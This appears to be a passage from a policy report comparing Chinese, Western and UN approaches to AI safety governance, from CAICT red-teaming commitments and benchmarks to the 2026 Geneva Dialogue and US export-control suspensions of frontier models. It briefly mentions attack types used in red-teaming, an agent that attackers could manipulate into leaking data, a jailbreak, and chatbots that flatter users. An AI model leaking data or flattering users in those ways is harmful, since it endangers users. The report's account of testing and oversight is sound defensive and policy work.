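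Whether DeepSeek took part matters less than it may seem, because the disclosures contained so little information. CAICT and AIIA published short summaries of 43 practices on a shared website. They cover subjects such as safety teams, risk baselines, simulated attack methods and emergency plans. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic" and lacking detailed insights into individual companies. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy is much better evidence of its intentions.

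### From a promise to test to a certificate

The second Chinese commitment covers red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Signatories promise to have a specialised team do this before they release or update a model. Each company chooses the team and the attacks, and it also decides whether the results are good enough, because the commitment sets no pass mark.

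According to CAICT's report, it is good practice for testers to plan their attacks as an intruder would. This includes trying to make the model leak information or ignore ethical rules, and looking for weaknesses that appear only in a long conversation or when an attacker combines text with images. Western developers test their models in a similar way, although Chinese testers may also look for forbidden political content.

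Companies tell CAICT about their methods, and the public sees a summary. In the July 2025 disclosures, companies described how they test their models, but the published descriptions were too general to show how well a particular model had performed. CAICT didn't claim to have verified the disclosures. In January 2026 it wrote that industry could use outside testing and controlled trials to ensure that disclosures are true.

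CAICT also tests models itself through the AI Safety Benchmark, a separate programme it launched in 2024 with AIIA and more than 30 organisations. CAICT says the benchmark uses over 20 attack methods and more than a million test items. These tests could provide the independent check that the disclosures lack.

In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had signed the pledge to red-team their models. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In one group of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attacks. Some of the models may predate the pledge, so the results do not prove that any company broke it.

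ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results. Readers therefore usually can't tell which model did badly. For example, CAICT reported that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model had risen by 200 per cent under attack, but did not name the model. It has occasionally been more open, naming DeepSeek's R1 when it and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the model's reasoning. Ant Group was an awkward choice of co-tester because it is itself a signer and competes with DeepSeek.

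In March 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of evaluations. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The categories included coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies build large models. A company with a weak product could choose not to register, so the certificates will be better evidence about the companies that seek them than about the industry as a whole.

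CAICT's tests also cover less than its benchmark does. A second version of the benchmark, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* welcomed the change, since the tests CAICT published in 2025 had covered only coding models and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new version. The first results of the year were for agents that run on personal devices. These agents produced little harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

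A company that fails a CAICT test may lose a certificate that would have helped it win customers. None of the commitments provides for a fine, a recall or expulsion from the alliance. The law does not fully fill this gap. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

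The less visible pressure on developers, which comes from CAICT's ties to regulators, may be stronger. CAICT works for the ministry that regulates the industry, and one of its officials, Wei Kai, is a vice-chair of the AI safety working group in China's main standards committee for the subject. Other vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A developer that repeatedly does badly in CAICT's tests therefore has reason to worry about what the next standard will contain. This is an inference from CAICT's position, and there is no public example of a company changing a model because CAICT threatened it with regulation.

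The consequences are clearer when a company breaks a binding rule. In July 2025, the internet regulator in Guangdong province took down an AI app for violations, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Regulators have no comparable power over a company that breaks the red-teaming promise, unless the same failure also breaks a law.

### An earlier pledge that came before binding rules

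Chinese companies have some reason to treat an AIIA pledge as a preview of regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations on AI governance, and the alliance created an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). Singer writes that these recommendations became the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules took effect in 2022 and 2023. The Cyberspace Administration led them, but the industry ministry also signed both.

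By starting with a pledge before it regulates, a ministry can learn what companies already do, find wording the industry will accept and discover which demands are impractical. Companies can influence the rules early, although officials control the text. Once the regulation appears, a company that ignored the pledge has more work to do than one that followed it.

The sequence does not show that the pledge caused the regulations. Deepfakes and recommendation algorithms worried the public in many countries, and the Chinese government could have regulated them without AIIA's help. Singer does not compare the pledge and the regulations clause by clause, so it is hard to judge how much of the pledge went into the regulations.

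There are early signs that something similar is happening with the 2024 commitments. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which closely resembles the first commitment in specifying how companies should organise safety work and control risks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics reviews that require companies to set up AI ethics committees. The commitments were at most one influence on these measures, because China had general rules on ethics committees in science before the companies signed.

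Regulators have not yet made the most demanding parts of the commitments, such as red-teaming before every release, legally binding. The pledge contains no duty to stop, so turning it into law by the usual route would not create one unless officials added it.

### Progress in 2026

The number of signers has not grown much, and CAICT counted 22 in January 2026, the same as the previous July. Instead, AIIA has added commitments on new subjects. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed its commitments on the safety of AI agents, a subject that had disappeared from the main text seven months earlier. Within weeks, several Chinese agencies were warning the public about OpenClaw, a popular agent that attackers could manipulate into leaking data. AIIA responded by collecting good practice from cloud providers and running security tests.

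Individual developers also took safety measures. Concordia AI reported in the autumn that ByteDance had created a safety department, Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks. ByteDance's cloud business and Zhipu had signed the 2024 commitments, but Moonshot was not among the 22 signers. As with the Seoul commitments, whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to whether it acts. The companies may have been motivated more by their models' growing abilities than by any promise.

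### Whether "voluntary" means the same thing

"Voluntary" has much the same legal meaning in both systems, but in practice they differ, beginning with who asks companies to sign. The British and South Korean governments had little authority over most of the companies they invited to sign in Seoul. CAICT, in contrast, belongs to a ministry that regulates all the companies on its list, and two of those companies belong to state-owned groups. China Mobile is therefore in a very different position from Meta when a government body asks it to make a voluntary commitment.

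But Chinese companies have some choice. Moonshot developed one of China's best-known models without signing the pledge. At least four of the 22 signers made no disclosure in July 2025, and CAICT mentions no consequences for them. If the pledge were in effect an order, the ministry would probably have obtained disclosures from all 22.

Both Chinese and Western safety commitments can become law. The EU and California have adopted versions of the company safety frameworks, so Western signers, like Chinese ones, could be preparing for regulation. Chinese commitments can become law more directly because the organisation that drafts them also tests the models and helps write the standards. The Chinese process is also less independent, since Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile helped with the CAICT report on the signers' progress.

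Western and Chinese safety commitments differ most in who can find out that a company has broken them. METR and the Midas Project can compare a Western company's published framework with its promise and name the company if it falls short. Chinese companies disclose less to the public, and CAICT usually anonymises its results, which protects them from such criticism. The state may know much more than it publishes, but outsiders cannot judge whether it uses that knowledge to make companies keep their promises.

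Western developers that weakened their pledges to pause rewrote their own policies and accepted the criticism. Chinese signers cannot do this because the text they signed belongs to CAICT. Judging by the count of 22 signers, none of the original 17 appears to have left by January 2026. Staying requires little of them, however, because a company can keep a promise to set "realistic" baselines and take "appropriate" measures without changing much of what it does.

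## What happens when both models meet at the United Nations

China and the main Western governments have made most of their AI commitments in separate places. At the United Nations they had to agree on one set of rules about who takes part and in what role. In September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wide-ranging text on digital policy. It commits them to creating two AI bodies, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would discuss what to do. The UN's plans under the Compact also include a proposed Global Fund on AI. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian university centre and an international coalition on digital rights, want the Dialogue to promote the fund as a way to pay for skills and infrastructure in poorer countries.

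Governments left the working rules for the AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue for later. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy, describes several months of negotiation in New York in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The negotiations led to resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

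### Who negotiates and who only speaks

Governments had more access to the drafting than anyone else. Member states attended two consultations before the United Nations published its *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) in February, while other stakeholders attended one.

The drafters also narrowed what the new bodies could discuss. The opening lines of an early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The United Nations draft of 17 July stated that the panel and the Dialogue themselves would stay out of military AI, and governments kept that sentence in the resolution.

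The adopted rules give governments and everyone else different powers at each step:

| Step | Governments | Companies, academics and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for both bodies | Negotiated and adopted them | Gave their views in consultations |
| Topics of each Dialogue | Two co-chairs, so far both ambassadors, choose them | Send suggestions |
| Debate | Speak, and have a high-level segment | Speak in plenary and thematic discussions |
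| Summary of each Dialogue | The co-chairs write it | Send suggestions |
| "Common understandings" in 2027 | Negotiate them | Send contributions for governments to take into account |
| Choice of panel members | Nominate candidates, and appoint the panel through the General Assembly | Individuals can apply |

Governments had assigned roles step by step, so they had less need of the disputed phrase "in their respective roles" from the 2005 Tunis Agenda, which they did not repeat.

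The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Their summary is not binding and does not need any government's approval. For the second Dialogue, however, the co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which will feed into a review of the Compact. Companies and campaigners therefore have less access once governments start to agree on a text than they do during earlier discussions.

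### What each side wanted and got

China got much of what it had publicly sought. The Dialogue is inside the UN and open to every state, and only governments negotiate. Its listed topics include open-source models and access to high-performance computing for developing countries, both long-standing Chinese themes. But the resolution mentions neither sovereignty nor a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, the phrase China used in 2024 to object to export controls. The topics also include human rights and "robust human oversight". The Dialogue is a two-day annual discussion, much less than the international governing body that China said in 2023 it was ready to discuss.

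The European Union prioritised science. Tanner and colleagues report that in Geneva, Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The resolution provides for such a baseline but contains no minimum standard for developers, so it does little to prevent such a race.

The resolution passed without a vote in August 2025, according to UN General Assembly records, and the United States did not insist on one. Its later statements were much more hostile. In a response quoted by Concordia AI, the United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence" and added that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". Neither body can dictate anything, so the objection is hard to defend as a description of the resolution. It makes more sense as a warning about what governments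 might later build on the two bodies.

Groups outside government wanted different things. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, asked for industry to participate "on equal footing with governments". The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the UN to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, and to distinguish civil society from other non-state actors. Without that distinction, companies could fill every speaking slot meant for "stakeholders".

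CCG and GNI made the most detailed procedural demands. They wanted an advisory group drawn from all sectors, working groups between the two sessions, quotas for civil society and academic speakers, and public explanations of how submissions had affected the outcome. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights organisation, wrote to the co-chairs that legitimate results required engaging all stakeholders, and cited earlier UN texts in which governments had accepted this.

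None of these groups got equal footing, but the organisers let stakeholders as well as states apply to lead the thematic discussions. The United Nations (2026) received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations.

### Two days in Geneva

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, no earlier international forum on AI had brought all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society. The UN invited all 193, but its page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 represented organisations from outside government. An earlier account, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue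 on AI Governance* (2026), puts attendance at 2,200. Even on the lower count, the meeting was much broader than the Bletchley summit.

The invitations to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance treated governments and other stakeholders differently. ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) offered heads of state and government "a dedicated opportunity" to address the audience. A later letter, ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), told stakeholders that they would have to sign up separately to speak. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave three and a half hours to governmental plenaries and one hour to a separate stakeholder plenary. The two groups also met in the thematic discussions and in a 90-minute closing session.

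UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments not to let the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a term for writing software by telling an AI roughly what one wants. He proposed a pledge on children's safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject that governments had excluded from the Dialogue.

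The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the country as absent. That is an overstatement, but sending a working-level speaker to a meeting with 60 ministers suggests that Washington attached little importance to the event.

In a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but found that opportunities for direct engagement with governments "remained limited" and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented among speakers. They also asked the organisers to tell speakers about panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some had found out late. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI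 Governance* records a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, where participants complained that some of the consultations had been "more monologue than dialogue".

Governments from the Global South may have gained more. Tanner and colleagues report on a private discussion among specialists later in July, at which more than one participant called the Geneva meeting the first genuine opportunity for those governments to shape global AI governance. Other participants thought the debate had been abstract and had left no clear next steps.

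### What 1,500 submissions can show

Before the session, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some of the best available evidence that the choice between the two models affects the substance of the rules. An agenda set only by governments would put help with skills and computing first, while one set by everyone who made a submission would probably put safety first.

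The method limits how much weight the result can bear. ITU gives no percentages and does not explain how it decided that a theme came "first". CCG and GNI's submission reproduces the questions, however, and nobody had to rank anything. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes, in no order:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
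- compatibility between different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models.

The UN most likely counted how many respondents in each group chose each theme. Such a count measures how widely a group shares a concern, but not how strongly its members feel about it. If 90 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 85 chose safety, capacity-building would come first, although most governments would have asked for both. CCG and GNI did ask for both, so their submission would have added one to each total.

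The themes are also broad. CCG and GNI chose safety, but they wanted the Dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological dangers and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. The total for safety would include both their choice and that of a researcher who fears losing control of AI, so the result does not show that most groups share the concerns behind the Seoul commitments.

The submissions also came from people and organisations that chose to write, so they were not a representative sample. The form recorded a category for each, such as "International Organisation" for the OECD (2026). If every UN member state had sent one submission, governments would still have supplied only about 13 per cent of the total. But governments could also give their views in consultations that the co-chairs were holding at the same time, according to *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI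 governance* from IISD, a research institute on sustainable development.

Aneja and Gupta found that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. This makes it less likely that well-funded Western campaigners wrote most of the submissions from outside government. Without a count that combines region and group, African governments and European campaigners could still account for much of the difference, but governments may also differ from their own citizens. A ministry that has to supply computers and training has reason to put capacity first, while a local rights group sees what happens when officials use a faulty system.

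Different priorities going in did not necessarily produce different priorities coming out. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

1. AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs sustained investment.
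3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The second area is entirely about capacity, and the first is partly about it. Most groups outside government had put safety first, but it has no area of its own, though child protection covers some of it. The rights coalitions had asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance, but none of the four areas includes a ban. Governments' priorities therefore seem to have influenced the result more than those of other groups, even though governments probably sent only a small share of the submissions.

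### The scientific panel

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No country or employer can have more than two members, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations (2026).

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. China has the maximum of two members: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a laboratory established by the Zhejiang provincial government, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Concordia AI points out that both men's work focuses on applications, capacity-building and institutions. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

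The members published a preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue. Its main warning, according to IISD, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. All other countries share the remaining 10 per cent or so, which helps explain why so many governments prioritise capacity.

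The panel covers more subjects than the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which dropped subjects such as bias and the environment in the expectation that others would cover them. The panel's seven areas include the environment, human rights and child safety, and it documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. They had little choice, because governments had already specified in the resolution that the annual report should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel says policymakers need evidence to act but may get clear evidence too late, yet the restriction prevents its members from telling governments which precautions to take in the meantime. Aneja and Gupta add that the report seldom identifies which companies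 and governments are responsible for the harms it describes. The panel plans a separate brief on which governance instruments work, which could come close to advice without recommending policies.

On 8 July, two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a critique in Tech Policy Press titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* (2026). On the opening day, ITU had set out the UN's position that the panel's members are independent of "any government, company, or institution, including the United Nations" and were selected through an open call and an independent review.

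The rules support that position only in part. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. But a conflict of interest does not disqualify anyone, and the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate. Companies may help pay for the panel, though the UN must make their contributions public. Someone with Wang's connections to a large developer and a provincial government can therefore serve without breaking any rule, as could an American with similar connections. This does not show that a government or company influenced the findings, but readers have to take the members' independence partly on trust.

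### Chief executives beside heads of state

Companies had a more prominent role elsewhere in the UN system that same week. The AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU helped launch to bring technology executives together with heads of state, first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Tanner and colleagues name the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo among its members, but no campaigners or Chinese executives.

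The commission is modelled on an earlier broadband commission that ITU ran with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Companies that sell chips and cloud services have useful knowledge about this problem and would also profit from solving it.

An executive had to apply for a speaking slot in the Dialogue but sits on the commission as a member beside presidents. Membership is closer to the "equal footing" that CCIA had asked for than anything in resolution 79/325, but it is limited to invited executives and gives rights groups nothing. The commission cannot make rules, so companies are not governing AI through the UN, but they do get regular access to heads of state under a UN agency's name.

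The Chinese think tank CAICT also used ITU's summit that week to launch an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. CAICT is outside the network in which Western-aligned governments compare such methods, so its inclusion in the programme shows one practical advantage of the UN system.

### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. They must lead negotiations among governments on common understandings, which is harder than writing a summary because a government can ignore a sentence it dislikes in a summary but may refuse to agree to it in a negotiated text.

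Civil society groups want to influence that text before the negotiations close. The five coalitions asked the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, which falls between the two Dialogues, and to consult people there about the agenda. Aneja and Gupta go further and call for formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the findings, regional meetings with their own resources, and enforceable duties on governments and developers. The Dialogue has no authority to impose such duties, so governments would have to create that authority.

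The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Some of the specialists at the July discussion understood that it has a mandate to meet only once more, while the panel has three years. In the resolution, governments decided to hold the Dialogue annually, alternating between Geneva and New York, but left open whether both bodies would continue. They can decide this when they review the Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. More than 500 of the submissions had asked for the process to continue after Geneva.

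On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The New York session and the start of the Compact review both fall before that deadline. But common understandings on priorities would be only a first step towards a framework, and neither the Dialogue nor the panel has any power to oversee developers. Governments would have to agree to create that power, and the United States has already rejected the idea that the UN should direct AI governance. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to agree.

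## Where each side departs from its stated model

Both Western governments and China have departed from the governance models they defend. The European Union has passed a binding law, the US government has forced a company to withdraw two AI models, and in 2026 China and the United States agreed to discuss AI incidents with each other instead of in a wider forum.

### The EU's law and its code of practice

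The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the AI Act in 2024. It covers general-purpose models, which other firms can build into their own products. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document each one, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

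The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

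Because the duties are broad, a code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which ended in July 2025, and about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, rights groups and copyright holders, could comment. Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must still show compliance in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was among the first signers.

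Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which civil society groups criticised as privileged access to a text meant to constrain those companies. But the participants did not have the final say, because the Commission and the member states had to judge the code adequate before companies could rely on it.

This is broadly what China says it wants, with outsiders contributing and public authorities deciding. The main difference is how far the public can follow and challenge the process. The EU published successive drafts under a law that an elected parliament passed and courts can review, whereas CAICT drafted the Chinese safety commitments without explaining what the companies had changed.

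### A treaty that governments finished in private

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members drafted the text with the EU, observer states such as the United States and Japan, and six other countries, including Australia and Israel, but China did not take part.

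Experts, companies and civil society organisations helped with the preparatory work. Natorski reports that governments then excluded outside observers from the most sensitive stage of the negotiations. The United States had asked for this because it did not want to disclose states' positions. At the time, the Biden administration was supporting the multistakeholder model in other forums.

Civil society groups complained that they had lost access while governments settled the hardest questions, including how far the treaty should bind private companies. In the final text, the duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but each government may choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. Rights groups had wanted the same duties for public authorities and all companies. Access to the negotiations might not have won them a stricter treaty, since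 the United States could still have refused to sign one, but it would have let them see which governments opposed stricter terms.

Some campaigners still supported the treaty despite being excluded from the drafting. They could object to how governments wrote it and still prefer it to a voluntary code. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, for example, wanted G7 leaders to ratify it.

### How often governments decide

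Closed negotiations often follow open consultations in AI governance, according to Natorski's chapter on how governments coordinate on AI in the G7, the OECD, the UN and several newer forums. Natorski supports the claim that states stay in control with examples from three stages.

The first stage is setting the agenda. Japan, Italy and Canada each brought AI into the G7 while holding its presidency. For the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a group of experts from inside and outside government prepared an input document, and intergovernmental committees then developed and adopted the text. Natorski, citing an anonymous interview with a government representative, adds that the chairman steered the discussion towards a framework the United States could accept.

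Military AI is the clearest example of the second stage, negotiation. More than 2,000 delegates, including researchers, company representatives and campaigners, attended the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before the summit began. Delegates from outside government could discuss the subject at length, but it was too late for them to change what governments would endorse.

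At the third stage, implementation, the G7 governments left each jurisdiction free to apply the Hiroshima code in its own way. Governments are likewise responsible for turning UN resolutions into national policy. Natorski quotes civil society organisations that said the American-led resolution of 2024 "does not reflect a true multistakeholder model", although it gave outsiders a larger role than the Chinese-led one did.

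This evidence documents formal decisions well but is weaker on influence. Natorski used public documents, direct observation of UN and military AI meetings, and anonymous interviews, up to mid-2025. A company that persuades a minister in private would leave little trace in these sources. Natorski acknowledges that industry, experts and civil society may influence governments indirectly, and leaves the question to later research.

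The choice of cases also favours the conclusion. Most are agreements between governments, where we would expect governments to decide, while the Seoul commitments left companies to set their own risk thresholds. Natorski also overstates the case on China by writing that its 2023 Initiative treats countries as the only actors in international cooperation on AI. The Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals, though it gives them no vote.

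If Natorski is right that states make the formal decisions, this is more awkward for Western governments than for China. China has always said that states should decide, so it is not departing from its model when they do.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Trump administration came into office promising to keep the government out of the AI industry's way. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, seemed consistent with that promise. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

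The framework concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. Agencies were to measure these abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified as "covered frontier models". Developers have a part in designing the framework, but the order mentions no role for civil society. The order also rules out using this part to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

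Ten days later the government used a different power, export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. To make sure it complied, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers that day.

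The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and replied that other public models already had the capabilities the jailbreak revealed. The company was defending its own product, so its view of the danger is hardly neutral, but the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

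The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release. Trump's order had invited developers to do much the same voluntarily.

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for a directive. About two weeks later, the administration cleared a broad launch.

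Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, treats these events as the start of a licensing system. Conner made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably treat an official request as an order.

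This reading extends beyond the administration's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. So did *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), by the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee.

Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing, because the administration relied on no statute that permits it, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. This seems right about the order, but the government stopped Fable 5 with export controls, and the company complied within hours, before any court could consider the matter.

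"Licensing" may even be too generous a term, since an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, or whether a developer may still share a model with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before Fable's launch.

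Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offers the less charitable explanation that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic after a long dispute over military uses of its models. The dispute was real, but revenge against Anthropic does not easily explain why OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

Some American critics compare the new arrangement with China's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, observes that the Chinese government holds a veto over AI products and their output, and warns that government vetting could lead the United States in the same direction. The comparison is partly fair, since developers in both countries now have reason to seek official approval before a major release. But China's assessments openly include political content, while the American order is about hacking. Conner worries that officials could secretly demand control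 over models' output, but gives no example of this happening.

The framework also covers less than the alarm about national security suggests. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and relies on developers' cooperation. Advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen are therefore outside it.

### State laws that enforce company promises

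Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have taken a more orderly route by passing laws that require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

| State | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
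|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Suppose a company's framework requires it to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Under the Seoul commitments, researchers could criticise the company if they found out. California's law requires the company to follow its published framework, so the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for the skipped test. New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for the companies it covers, which have more than $500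 million in annual revenue.

However, the company still writes the framework. In California it can also weaken a threshold if it publishes the new version and its reasons, much as it could under the Seoul commitments. The law therefore stops a developer from quietly ignoring its framework, but the developer can still back away from it publicly, as several leading companies did with their pledges to pause.

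Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of whether these developers do what they have promised, starting in 2028. The audits address one of the main complaints about the Seoul commitments, although an auditor can only hold a company to its own framework, however weak.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China says every country should have an equal part in governing AI, but its most direct discussions of AI risk in 2026 were with the United States alone. The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that it was the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

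Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media were vaguer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the exchange within consultations on the economy and trade.

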